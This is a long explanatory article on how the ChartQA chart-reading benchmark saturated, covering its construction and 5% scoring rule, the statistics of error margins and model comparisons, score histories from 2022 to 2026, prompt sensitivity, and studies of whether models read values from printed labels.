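# Benchmark saturation: how ChartQA stopped separating the strongest AI models, and what replaced it

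## How a test separates models and how it stops doing so

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. ChartQA, which Ahmed Masry and colleagues released in 2022, gives a model an image of a chart and a question about it, and the model replies with a word or a number. Models that take both images and text as input and answer in text are called vision-language models. In 2022 the best score on ChartQA was about 45%. Top scores are now above 90% and so close together that ChartQA no longer shows which of the strongest available models (the frontier models) reads charts best. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated, and since 2024 they have built several harder chart benchmarks to replace ChartQA.

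Seeing why saturation happens, and whether a harder benchmark cures it, takes a little statistics.

### Scores, questions and chance

A benchmark score is an average. In the simplest scheme each question earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the score is the total divided by the number of questions. A model that gets 2,250 of ChartQA's 2,500 test questions right scores 90%. (ChartQA accepts a number within 5% of the reference answer, but the averaging works the same way.)

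Most of those 2,500 questions don't help rank two good models, because both models get them right or both get them wrong. Only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the gap between their scores. If there are 100 such questions, those 100 determine which model ranks higher.

*DatBench* (2026), a study of 33 vision-language datasets by a team at the company DatologyAI, measured each question's discrimination, or power to tell models apart. The team ran 27 small models, of 1 to 10 billion parameters, and computed for each question the correlation between getting it right and doing well overall. The correlation is high when strong models get the question right and weak ones miss it. A question that every model misses doesn't help separate them. On some questions the correlation was negative, meaning that weaker models tended to do better than stronger ones, which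 the team attributes to causes such as leaked test questions or sensitivity to the prompt. The 40% of questions with the highest discrimination accounted for about 90% of the total.

Then there is chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool that its makers could equally well have used. Another draw would have produced a slightly different score, and the standard error is the typical size of that variation. For a score $s$ (written as a fraction) on $n$ independent questions it is

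$$\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$$

For 2,500 questions at 90%, that gives $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/2500} = 0.006$, or 0.6 percentage points. A comparison involves two uncertain scores, so the standard error of the difference is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, about 0.85 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% threshold of about 1.7 points: two equally good models would show a gap that large only about one time in twenty. The same arithmetic for other cases:

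| Questions | Both scores near | Standard error of one score | Standard error of the difference | Gap needed at the 95% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 90% | 0.6 points | 0.85 points | 1.7 points |
| 2,500 | 45% | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 60% | 1.5 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 45% | 5.0 | 7.0 | 14 |

As scores approach the top of a benchmark's range, the margin of error narrows, but the gaps between models shrink faster. The hard benchmark in the last row has plenty of room above its best models, which score 45%, but with only 100 questions its margin of error may be too wide to rank them.

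Difficulty does not make up for small size in a benchmark of ordinary questions. If the models miss every question, the benchmark gives no information, and once they get some right, the usual statistics apply. People who build small, hard benchmarks sometimes assume otherwise, because nobody solves a very hard problem by guessing. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, accepts that reasoning for a famous open problem, where a single success is impressive on its own.

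The formula can also understate the margin of error, because it assumes that questions are independent, and benchmarks often ask several questions about one text or picture. Miller's example is DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages. Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 points when treating the questions as independent and 1.34 points when accounting for shared passages. Margins for a chart benchmark could be too small for the same reason, so it helps to check how many questions share a chart.

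Models also vary from one run to the next. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluation results, the scores from two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. The formula covers this variation when a model answers each question once. Rerunning the benchmark and reporting the spread, however, measures only the variation between runs. Wang imagines two models that each give the same answers on every run, one right on 50 questions out of 100 and the other on 52. Reruns would show no variation, yet the two-question lead could easily vanish on another 100 questions.

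### Comparing two models question by question

The 1.7-point threshold applies when a reader has only the two models' overall scores. A reader who also has their individual answers can detect a smaller difference, because the questions on which the models agree drop out of the comparison.

Suppose that models A and B answer the same 2,500 questions, and that A alone is right on 60 and B alone on 40. The gap is 20 questions, or 0.8 points. Judged by headline scores around 90%, that is less than one standard error and means nothing. But the standard error of a question-by-question comparison is very nearly the square root of the number of split questions divided by the total, here $\sqrt{100}/2500$, or 0.4 points. The gap is now two standard errors and just passes the 95% threshold. (Only just. An exact test, which asks how often 100 fair coin flips would land at least as unevenly as 60 to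 40, gives 5.7% and narrowly fails it.)

The gain arises because models tend to miss the same questions. If two models at 90% made independent mistakes, they would split on about 450 questions, which gives the earlier figure of $\sqrt{450}/2500$, or 0.85 points. Wang compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models, mainly on coding, mathematics and other text benchmarks, and found that, as a rule of thumb, the standard error of the gap is about the same as that of a single score when there is one answer per question. If this holds for charts, two models near 90% on ChartQA would typically split on some 225 questions and need a gap of about 1.2 points. A and B, with 100 split questions, would therefore be easier to separate than a typical pair.

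Averaging several answers per question makes it possible to detect even smaller gaps between models. Wang estimates the smallest reliable gap between two models that score near 50% on HumanEval, a coding benchmark of 164 problems. The estimate is 11 points when only headline scores are compared, 8 points when the models are compared question by question, and 2 to 4 points when that comparison also averages over repeated answers.

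This analysis isn't possible when a leaderboard gives only one number per model, so Wang asks leaderboard maintainers to publish results for each question. With those results, a benchmark that looks exhausted may still separate some models, though its size limits how small a difference it can detect. Miller estimates that even when models are compared question by question, a benchmark needs about 1,000 independent questions to detect a true 3-point difference four times out of five. The number of questions needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so on the same assumptions, detecting a 1-point difference takes nearly 9,000.

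### The ceiling

Benchmarks mark responses against an answer key, and answer keys contain mistakes. If 5% of the key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores about 95%, which is the benchmark's ceiling. Headroom is the distance from the best model's score to the ceiling (or, in some comparisons, to the human score). If the best model scores 91%, it has four points of headroom rather than nine. On a benchmark of 2,500 questions, four points leave room for fewer than three successive improvements large enough to detect reliably from headline scores, compared with about twenty between 45% and 95%.

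*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) describes this situation in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems where about 5% of the questions were faulty and the leading models scored about 95%. To find out whether models with such high scores were still making real mistakes, the team took samples from 15 older benchmarks, gave every question to several frontier models, and inspected by hand each question that at least one model missed. They corrected wrong answers in the key and removed questions that were ambiguous or broken. On most of the 15 benchmarks, more than half of the models' apparent failures came from faults in the benchmark. The rest were real mistakes, and on most of the cleaned sets no model reached 100%.

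A model can score above the ceiling because it gets credit for a wrong answer that matches a wrong key. This can happen when the model misreads an ambiguous question the way the key's author did, or when it saw the key in training. On four of the benchmarks, including GSM8K, Vendrow and colleagues found that the share of faulty questions was larger than frontier models' reported error rate, so the models must have matched the key on some of the faulty questions.

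Nobody knows a benchmark's exact ceiling. One way to estimate it is to check a sample of the answer key, but small samples give imprecise estimates. *CHIRP* (2025) reports 9 wrong answers among 100 questions from GQA, a benchmark about photographs. The 95% interval for the error rate runs from 3.4% to 14.6%, which puts GQA's ceiling between about 85% and 97%. Another way is to fit a curve to the best scores over time and see where it flattens. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) does this for several text benchmarks and estimates ceilings of 94% for MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, and 92% for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The same method gives an impossible 104% for HumanEval, so these estimates are rough at best.

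Errors in a test's answer key lower the highest score a model can get with correct answers, but they may not change how models rank. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that an average of at least 3.3% of labels are wrong across ten datasets. Correcting the labels in two of them, the well-known image collections ImageNet and CIFAR-10, did not change the rankings. This is less reassuring when models score close to the maximum, because faulty questions can then make up a good part of the few on which models still differ.

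### Saturation and stagnation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and approaching its ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated.

The distinction between saturation and stagnation affects what to do next. On a saturated benchmark, the best models have little room left to improve. A stagnated one may have too few questions, or all current models may share a weakness that a new kind of model will overcome, spreading the scores out again. Telling the two apart requires an estimate of the highest achievable score, and Akhtar and colleagues use the highest score any model has reached. As they acknowledge, a cluster of models stuck at 45% can therefore get a high value on their saturation index, a number from 0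 to 1 that measures how close together the top scores are, so one has to consider how high the scores are as well as the index.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* uses a simpler definition, in which a benchmark is saturated when the spread of scores among models of the same period shrinks towards zero. This doesn't account for sampling error, even though a one-point spread can be informative on a test with 50,000 questions but not on one with 100. The definition from Akhtar and colleagues is more useful because it compares the spread with its uncertainty.

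Neither definition of saturation depends on human scores, so a model can reach the human score, a milestone that announcements often report, without the benchmark being saturated. If people score 85% on a 2,500-question benchmark and three models score 86%, 90% and 94%, the benchmark still ranks the models without difficulty. Human scores are also imprecise. *ChartMuseum* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a harder chart benchmark of the same name, reports a human score of 93%, based on a majority vote of three annotators on 100 questions. By the formula above, that score has a margin of error of about five points either way.

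If a benchmark is sound, saturation can mean that models have mastered the task. Akhtar and colleagues treat saturation as a problem only when it doesn't reflect that mastery.

### Signs to look for

Saturation leaves traces in published results, often before anyone runs a formal test.

- The top scores lie within the margin of error. Tang and colleagues describe ChartQA scores as "clustered tightly between 85% and 90%". The two ends of that range are far enough apart to be reliable on 2,500 questions, but neighbours within it often are not. On the 1,000 test questions of ChartMuseum, where scores ran from 16% to 63%, they found that gaps of 3 to 4 points generally held up in question-by-question comparisons.
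- Small models draw level with large ones. *Pixtral 12B* (2024), the technical report on a model with 12 billion parameters, gives that model 81.8% on ChartQA, against 85.1% for OpenAI's much stronger GPT-4o. On ChartMuseum, GPT-4o scored 42.2% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, 26.8%. This sign needs care, because a small model can also catch up by training heavily on questions of the same type.
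- A change of prompt moves scores more than a change of model. When the Pixtral team replaced a vague ChartQA prompt with one that spelled out the answer format, GPT-4o went from 58.0% to 85.1% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 39.6% to 87.6%. Under the clearer prompt the two models were 2.5 points apart. Qwen2-VL 7B went the other way, from 83.4% to 41.2%, mostly because it did not follow the formatting instructions. Prompts matter on benchmarks of any difficulty, but when the leaders are two points apart, the choice of prompt can decide who comes first.
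- The remaining errors lie in the key. All 27 of the small models in *DatBench* missed the same 57 ChartQA questions. The DatologyAI team had a stronger model, GPT-5.2, check those questions against the images and the key, and it judged 36 of them to be wrong, ambiguous or illegible. Those 36 are only 1.4% of the benchmark, but the team did not run this check on questions that at least one model got right, so the full number of faults is probably higher.

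## ChartQA: the test and its scores from 2022 to 2026

Masry, Do and colleagues (2022) created ChartQA to provide a benchmark with published charts and human-written questions. The large chart benchmarks of the time had neither, and models already scored far higher on them than they would on ChartQA.

### The charts and the questions

The team collected 20,882 bar, line and pie charts from four websites: Statista, a commercial statistics portal; the Pew Research Center, which publishes opinion surveys; Our World in Data; and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that publishes economic statistics.

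Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote 9,608 of the questions, two for each chart they saw. The team asked them for compositional questions, which take at least two operations, such as a sum and a comparison, and for visual questions, which refer to features like the colour of a line or the height of a bar. A typical visual question is "What is the value of the rightmost light blue bar?" In a sample of 300 human-written questions, 43% were compositional, 11% were visual, 33% were both, and the remaining 13% only asked for a single value.

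A second worker then answered each question. If the two answers matched exactly, the team accepted them. Otherwise, a researcher picked the final answer by hand. The workers' answers matched exactly on 61% of the questions. In a sample of 500 questions, they agreed on about 79% when the team ignored typos and differences of wording, such as "3$" and "3 dollars". They still disagreed on roughly one question in five, so some wrong answers may have ended up in the answer key.

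A language model generated the other 23,111 questions. Statista publishes a written summary with its charts, and the team trained Google's T5 model to pick out phrases in these summaries that could serve as answers, then write a question for each. Some of these questions had nothing to do with the chart, such as one about which province includes Cape Town, so the team dropped every question whose answer did not appear in the chart's data table. The team checked 1,250 of the remaining questions by hand, found 87% of them complete, answerable and correct, and removed the invalid ones from the test set.

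This filter also made the machine-generated questions easier. If the answer has to be in the data table, it is usually a value or a label that the reader can look up. A question that asks for a difference or an average rarely passes, because the result isn't in the table.

The test set has 1,250 human-written questions on 625 charts and 1,250 machine-generated questions on 987 charts. Because questions share charts, the usual formula somewhat understates the standard error. In the worst case for the human-written half, a model gets the two questions on each chart either both right or both wrong, and the true standard error is 1.4 times the formula's. The 1.7-point threshold for two models near 90% is therefore a little low, but usable.

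### What made it harder than earlier chart tests

FigureQA (2017) and DVQA (2018) each have well over a hundred thousand charts, which a program drew from made-up data. Their questions come from templates, and the answers come from a fixed list such as "yes", "no" and the labels on the axes. PlotQA (2020) uses real data, and some of its questions require calculating an answer that isn't on a fixed list. But plotting software still drew its charts, and its 28 million questions come from templates, none of which ask about a chart's appearance.

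Masry and colleagues ran models on all of these benchmarks. The best scores were about 95% on FigureQA, 94.5% on DVQA (when the models had to read the text in the image themselves), and 76% and 56% on the two versions of PlotQA. PReFIL, one of the leading models on the older tests, scored between 93% and 95% on FigureQA but 4.8% on ChartQA. PReFIL chooses from a fixed list of answers, and most ChartQA answers aren't on any such list.

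Extracting numbers from the image was only part of the difficulty. Even when the team supplied the data table along with the chart, the best model scored only 62% on ChartQA, compared with 99% on DVQA and 96% on the easier version of PlotQA. The models of 2022 could not work out what many of the ChartQA questions were asking for.

### The 5% rule

ChartQA's scoring rule, relaxed accuracy, treats numbers and words differently. A numeric response $r$ is right if it lies within 5% of the number $k$ in the answer key:

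$$|r - k| \le 0.05\,|k|$$

Any other response must match the answer key exactly. Masry and colleagues took the scoring rule from PlotQA because systems at the time estimated values from the positions of bars and points in the image, and the team did not want to penalise small measurement errors.

The tolerance is a percentage, so it widens as the number in the key grows. For a key of 4, a response must lie between 3.8 and 4.2, so a model counting bars has to get the count exactly right. For a key of 87, anything from 82.65 to 91.35 passes. For a key of 2008, every year from 1908 to 2108 passes.

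*EvoChart* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2024) pointed out this flaw with the example of a model that answers 1995 when the key is 2008. The flaw affects the first sample question in the ChartQA paper, which asks in what year opinions about Brazil's economy diverged most. The answer is 2015, so a model gets full credit for any year from 1915 to 2115, which includes every year on the chart. Such a question can only separate models that answer with a year from models that don't, so it raises nearly every model's score and barely changes the ranking. The overall effect depends on how many of the 2,500 answers are years.

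The problem is easy to fix, and later researchers have done so in several ways. Huang and colleagues built their own benchmark, EvoChart-QA, which labels each question so that values printed on the chart require an exact answer and values the reader has to estimate get the 5% tolerance. *Detecting and Understanding Ambiguity in Visualizations with Role-Playing Vision Language Model Interpretations* (2026), which used 689 questions from ChartQA's successor ChartQAPro, allowed an error of one year in answers that were years and 5% in other numbers. ChartQA has kept its original rule, and changing it now would make new scores incomparable with old ones.

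The exact-match rule for words, by contrast, is too strict. A model that answers "United States" when the key has "US" gets no credit, and neither does one that gives the right label inside a full sentence, unless the evaluator first extracts the label. This hardly mattered in 2022, because researchers trained their models on ChartQA's own training questions and the models learned to answer in the expected form. It matters a great deal for general-purpose chatbots, which tend to add explanations to their answers.

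### Other criticism from the EvoChart team

Huang and colleagues also argued that ChartQA makes models look better at reading charts than they are. One reason they gave is that the charts come from only four websites, mostly covering politics and economics and each with a house style, so a model can learn the styles instead of learning to read charts. The dataset's composition provides some support for this. Statista supplied about half of the charts with human-written questions and all of those with machine-generated questions, which is nearly nine in ten charts overall. Bar charts make up 65% of the human-written part and 89% of the machine-generated part.

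They are less convincing when they argue that ChartQA concentrates too much on reasoning. They say a model could correctly give the difference between two values without knowing either one. That seems unlikely under the 5% rule. If the values are 50 and 40, the answer must be within half a point of 10, so misreading one bar by a single point is enough to fail. The argument works better for questions about which of two bars is taller.

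The team also wrote 103 new questions about charts from ChartQA's training set, asking only for basic facts, with no complex reasoning. GPT-4o scored 85.7% on ChartQA and 45.8% on the new questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 81.3% to 18.1%, TinyChart (a small chart-specific model) from 83.6% to 45.8%, and Microsoft's small Phi-3-Vision from 81.4% to 52.6%.

With 103 questions, the margin of error is almost ten points either way. The drops are three to six times that, so they are real, but their cause is less clear. The team chose the questions, and "basic" questions can still be hard if they target unlabelled values or unusual visual features. The order of the models is also odd, with a 4-billion-parameter model first and Gemini 1.5 Pro a distant last, possibly because some of the small models had trained on these charts. The experiment does show that a model can score above 80% on ChartQA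 and still misread simple things on charts from the same collection.

### Scores at release

The 2022 models handled a chart in stages. A program called ChartOCR first found the bars, lines and axis labels in the image and rebuilt the data table. A second model then received the table and the question. One such model, TaPas, selected cells from the table and an operation to apply to them, such as a sum or an average. Masry and colleagues extended it into VisionTaPas, which also received the image and could calculate differences and ratios. T5 instead wrote the answer as text, and its variant VL-T5 also received image features.

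| Model (2022) | Human-written questions | Machine-generated questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 25.1% | 57.0% | 41.0% |
| TaPas | 28.7% | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| VL-T5 | 26.2% | 56.9% | 41.6% |
| VisionTaPas | 29.6% | 61.4% | 45.5% |
| VisionTaPas, trained first on PlotQA | 32.6% | 61.6% | 47.1% |
| VL-T5, trained first on PlotQA | 40.1% | 63.6% | 51.8% |

VisionTaPas scored about 45% on ChartQA, a figure people often give as the benchmark's starting point. VL-T5, with extra training on PlotQA, already scored 51.8%.

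At this level, the headline scores of two models must differ by about 2.8 points for the difference to be reliable. T5, TaPas and VL-T5 are too close to rank, VisionTaPas is ahead of all three, and the pretrained VL-T5 is well ahead of all the others. ChartQA could therefore detect the two advances that mattered in 2022, and scores still had plenty of room to rise.

The overall score is the plain average of the two halves, and even in 2022 it hid differences between them. When the team removed the difference and ratio operations from VisionTaPas, its score fell by 4.8 points on the human-written questions but rose slightly on the machine-generated ones, which rarely need subtraction. The average fell by only 1.8 points, too little to notice in headline scores. The team also checked the errors by hand and found that the models could not chain operations, such as adding two numbers and subtracting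 the sum from a third.

### From 45% to above 90%

The next table shows scores up to 2026. *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (Soarez, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) compiles the results for the chart-specific models of 2023 and 2024 and for GPT-4V, OpenAI's first widely available model with image input. LLM Stats' *ChartQA* web page lists scores as developers announce them. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, covers a family of open models. The latest figure is for Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Outside researchers Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured it in *ETCHR*.

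| Year | Model | Human-written | Machine-generated | Overall | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | VisionTaPas | 29.6% | 61.4% | 45.5% | Masry and colleagues |
| 2023 | Pix2Struct | 30.5% | 81.6% | 56.0% | Soarez and colleagues |
| 2023 | MatCha | 38.2% | 90.2% | 64.2% | Soarez and colleagues |
| 2023 | UniChart | 43.9% | 88.6% | 66.2% | Soarez and colleagues |
| 2023 | ChartLlama | 49.0% | 90.4% | 69.7% | Soarez and colleagues |
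| 2023 | GPT-4V | – | – | 78.5% | Soarez and colleagues |
| 2024 | ChartAssistant | 65.9% | 93.9% | 79.9% | Soarez and colleagues |
| 2024 | ChartGemma | 69.5% | 90.8% | 80.2% | Soarez and colleagues |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | – | – | 85.7% | Huang and colleagues |
| 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | – | – | 90.8% | Developer, via LLM Stats |
| 2025 | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | – | – | 89.5% | Developer, via LLM Stats |
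| 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick | – | – | 90.0% | Developer, via LLM Stats |
| 2025 | Qwen3-VL-235B | – | – | 90.3% | *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* |
| 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | – | – | 93.7% | Zhang and colleagues |

The best ChartQA score doubled between early 2022 and the middle of 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Over the next two years it rose by about three points.

The two halves of the test stopped being useful at different times. MatCha already scored 90% on the machine-generated questions in 2023, and researchers have learned very little from that half since. The overall score rose by 16 points from MatCha to ChartGemma, almost entirely because the score on human-written questions rose by 31 points. The score on machine-generated questions rose only from 90.2% to 90.8%.

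From then on, the machine-generated half of the test was mostly unhelpful for comparing good models. Suppose two models both score 95% on that half, but 84% and 87% on the 1,250 human-written questions. The three-point gap on the human-written questions is just above the threshold of about 2.8 points for significance at 95% confidence. In the overall score, the gap shrinks to 1.5 points, below the threshold of roughly 1.7.

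Scores on Wizwand, another site that collects them from papers, show how the overall average can hide larger differences between models on the two halves of the test. Wizwand's table *Document Understanding on ChartQA v1.0 (test)* lists a version of Qwen2.5-VL at 83.7% overall and Thyme, a model that crops and marks up images with code, at 86.1%. Thyme's 2.4-point lead combines a 7.5-point lead on the human-written questions (80.0% against 72.5%) with a 2.7-point deficit on the machine-generated ones. The site's numbers need some caution, because its row for GPT-4o gives 86.7% overall, although the scores it lists for the halves, 91.9% and 85.7%, average 88.8%.

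Since 2024, announcements of the leading models have generally given a single ChartQA score. Developers could have kept the test useful for a while longer by publishing the score on its human-written questions separately.

### Gaps between the leaders

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen3-VL-235B, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen2.5-VL-72B span 1.3 points, from 90.8% down to 89.5%, so no two of them differ by more than the 1.7-point threshold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the oldest of the four and has the highest score. Qwen3-VL-235B, the newest, came out 15 months later, and vision-language models improved a great deal on other tests in that time. By these figures, ChartQA stopped separating the best models about two years after its release.

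Kimi K2.5 is an apparent exception, with a score of 93.7%, 2.9 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Differences in testing could explain the gap, because Anthropic tested Claude, Zhang and colleagues tested Kimi, and ChartQA scores often differ by more than three points between set-ups. If the same team had tested both models in the same way, chance would not usually produce a gap this large.

Models with similar ChartQA scores can differ widely in how well they read other charts. In Huang and colleagues' results, Phi-3-Vision, CogVLM2 and ChartAssistant scored 81.4%, 81.0% and 79.9% on ChartQA. On EvoChart-QA, which uses charts from 140 websites, they scored about 39%, 22% and 13%. All three were well short of 90% on ChartQA, so ChartQA was becoming less informative about this ability before the top scores levelled off.

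### One model, several scores

Three teams have published ChartQA scores for Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model that anyone can download and test. The Qwen team reports 89.6% for the version that answers directly and 88.6% for the version that reasons at length first. Zhang and colleagues got 86.7% for the direct version. *An LMM for Precisely Grounding Elements in Documents* (2026), which introduces a document-reading model called PreciseDoc, reports 81.2%.

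Everyone uses the same test questions, so these differences must come from the procedure: the prompt, the model's settings, the way the team extracts an answer from the response, or the marking rule. PreciseDoc describes its measure as "text-matching accuracy", which may be stricter than the 5% rule. Its table also lists Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model from the same family, at only 70.7%. On the two other tests in that table, one on scanned documents and one on text in photographs, the newer model and Qwen3-VL-8B score within 0.1 points of each other. The newer model's ten-point drop on ChartQA alone therefore seems more likely to come from a change in how it phrases its answers than from worse chart reading.

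The Qwen team's scores for its competitors show much larger effects. The team measured OpenAI's GPT-5 at 59.7%, far below the 85.7% that Huang and colleagues give for the older GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.3% with full reasoning and 62.6% with a small reasoning budget. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 86.2%, several points below the figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet a year earlier.

The same report contains evidence that GPT-5 reads charts better than its ChartQA score suggests, which is lower than that of a chart-specific model from 2023. On the reasoning questions of CharXiv, a harder benchmark of charts from scientific papers, the Qwen team measured GPT-5 with minimal reasoning at 57.8%, about four points below the direct version of Qwen3-VL-235B (62.1%). On ChartQA the gap between the same two models is 31 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro likewise lost 21 points on ChartQA when its reasoning budget shrank,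 but only five on CharXiv's reasoning questions. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash scored higher on ChartQA without reasoning (69.0%) than with it (60.6%).

Answer format would explain all of this. GPT-5's 59.7% is close to the 58.0% that GPT-4o got with the Pixtral team's vague prompt, before a clearer prompt raised its score. This explanation is an inference that only the individual responses could confirm, but it fits the pattern better than a sudden inability to read bar charts.

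The best-known gap of 2024 also depends on how the test was set up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o by 5.1 points in the published figures, but by about half that when the Pixtral team gave both models the same clear prompt.

The choice of testing procedure can change a score by three to eight points for a small open model and by more than twenty for some proprietary ones, while the leading models are 1.3 points apart. A ranking assembled from different papers therefore mostly reflects who tested each model. Comparisons within one paper are safer, but a prompt may still suit one model better than another.

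### A small model above a larger family's newer one

Zhang and colleagues' results are a good case for checking this, because a proprietary model from 2026 scores below an open one with 8 billion parameters. For chart questions, their image editor, ETCHR, draws a red box around the relevant part of the chart, and a vision-language model then answers from the original and the marked copy. The team tested three models with and without the editor.

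| Model | ChartQA | ChartQA with the editor | CharXiv, descriptive questions | CharXiv, reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.2% | 83.3% | 93.8% | 68.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 86.7% | 88.4% | 85.0% | 47.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.7% | 94.1% | 98.3% | 77.1% |

On ChartQA, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is 5.5 points behind Qwen3-VL-8B, about three times the margin of error. On CharXiv, Flash-Lite leads by 9 points on descriptive questions and 21 on reasoning questions. A model that reads complicated scientific figures so much better should not do worse on simple bar charts from Statista.

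Zhang and colleagues ran every model at temperature 0, which makes answers as repeatable as possible, but they do not give the marking rule for ChartQA or the prompt for the runs without the editor. In the prompt for the runs with the editor, they tell the model to look at the boxed area and answer the question, but do not ask for a single word or number. In their sample response to a chart question, the model writes two full sentences rather than the value alone. If the marking involved exact matching, a model that gives longer answers would lose points for reasons unrelated to the chart. The results with the red box slightly support this reading, because Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was 3.4 points below Qwen3-VL-8B even though only Gemini had the box to show it where to look.

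The figures for Kimi K2.5 show a more ordinary problem with saturation. The editor raised the model's ChartQA score by 0.4 points, or ten questions in 2,500. Without question-by-question results, nobody can tell whether the editor helped at all. The same editor added 26 points on a jigsaw task where Kimi K2.5 started at 44.5%.

### Large and small models from one developer

Comparing models from one family avoids most set-up problems, because the same team tests them all and they tend to phrase answers similarly. The Qwen team reported the following results for the direct-answer versions of Qwen3-VL.

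| Parameters | ChartQA | CharXiv, reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 79.1% | 26.8% |
| 4 billion | 84.6% | 39.7% |
| 8 billion | 89.6% | 46.4% |
| 32 billion | 88.5% | 62.8% |
| 235 billion | 90.3% | 62.1% |

ChartQA clearly ranks the models up to 8 billion parameters, but not beyond that size. The 235-billion model leads the 8-billion one by 0.7 points on ChartQA, well within the margin of error, but by almost 16 points on CharXiv's reasoning questions. The 8-billion model is nominally ahead of the 32-billion one on ChartQA but trails it by 16 points on CharXiv.

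This is the clearest sign of saturation in the published scores, but its cause is less certain. ChartQA's questions may be too easy to need a larger model, or the small model may have caught up through training on similar material. Researchers have widely used ChartQA's 28,299 public training questions, which are about charts from the same four websites as the test. In either case, the score no longer reflects differences between models that are clear on other charts.

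### Who still reports it

The Qwen team still published ChartQA scores in November 2025, in a table with dozens of other benchmarks. Makers of proprietary frontier models seem to have largely stopped doing so. In mid-2026, LLM Stats listed 24 models, all with scores reported by their own developers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still at the top two years after its release. If Anthropic, OpenAI or Google had announced a higher score for a later model, that model should have taken the top place, though the site may have missed it.

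The lack of a reported score on a benchmark is weak evidence that the benchmark is saturated. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) documents the same omission for two text benchmarks, the exam collection MMLU and the mathematics set MATH-500, on which the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 reported no scores. The paper notes that a developer may also leave out a test because of its cost or because the result is unflattering. Another possible reason for leaving out ChartQA is that a model that gives long answers may get a low score that doesn't reflect its ability.

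The 2026 scores for Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3.5-9B come from outside researchers who used ChartQA to test a new method. ChartQA can still show whether a method helps when scores are lower. Soarez and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter model that scored 82.7%, compared with 80.2% for ChartGemma. Two scores near 80% must differ by about 2.2 points to be told apart, and this gain was 2.5 points. It came mainly from the human-written questions, where the new model scored 73.2% and ChartGemma 69.5%.

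## What a high ChartQA score shows

A model that scores above 90% on ChartQA may or may not be good at reading charts, depending on how it finds the answers. Publishers often print each value next to its bar or slice, so a model can answer many questions by reading labels, without judging sizes. Its training data may also have included thousands of similar charts, or the test answers themselves. Researchers have studied all of these possibilities, though mostly with models from 2024 and early 2025.

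### Answering from the printed text

Tang and colleagues distinguish textual reasoning, which uses the words and numbers printed on a chart, from visual reasoning, which uses positions, lengths, colours and shapes. To test how well textual reasoning alone works on ChartQA, they used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025. First, Claude saw each chart without the question and wrote out the title, the caption and any printed values. They let it note colours but told it not to estimate values from the drawing. Then Claude answered the question from this transcript alone.

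On ChartQA, Claude scored 74.1% from the transcript and 87.4% with the image. On the harder ChartMuseum, it scored 15.2% from the transcript and 61.3% with the image.

A model can get most of its ChartQA score from the printed text alone. When Masry and colleagues gave the models of 2022 each chart's full data table, the best still answered only 62% of the questions. Claude did better with a transcript that left out every value not printed on the chart. A good part of the rise in ChartQA scores since 2022 therefore probably comes from better reasoning about words and numbers, rather than better reading of the image.

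Only about 13 points of Claude's ChartQA score depended on having the image, which also helps explain why the benchmark separates good models so poorly. Suppose two models do equally well on everything the text can answer, but one gets 60% of the remaining 13 points and the other gets 80%. That big difference in visual reasoning would change the ChartQA score by less than 3 points.

This doesn't mean that Claude can't read charts. Reading labels is part of reading a chart, and people do it too. To write a useful transcript, Claude also has to see which number belongs to which bar. The experiment measures only what the questions require, and Claude may well use the bar heights when it has the image.

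### The same data without printed values

A more direct test is to remove the value labels. *ChartBench* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2023) plots the same data tables with and without printed values. It has 2,100 test charts of 42 kinds, and about three quarters have no value labels. On four of its five tasks, the model judges two statements about a chart, one true and one false, that differ in a single detail. It gets credit only if it judges both correctly, so random guessing would earn 25%. On the fifth task, the model gives a number, which must be within 5% of the answer key. ChartQA allows the same margin, but *ChartBench* leaves out questions about years.

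| Task | GPT-4o, labels | GPT-4o, no labels | GPT-4V, labels | GPT-4V, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the type of chart | 95.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| Check a single value | 87.5% | 37.5% | 72.5% | 7.5% |
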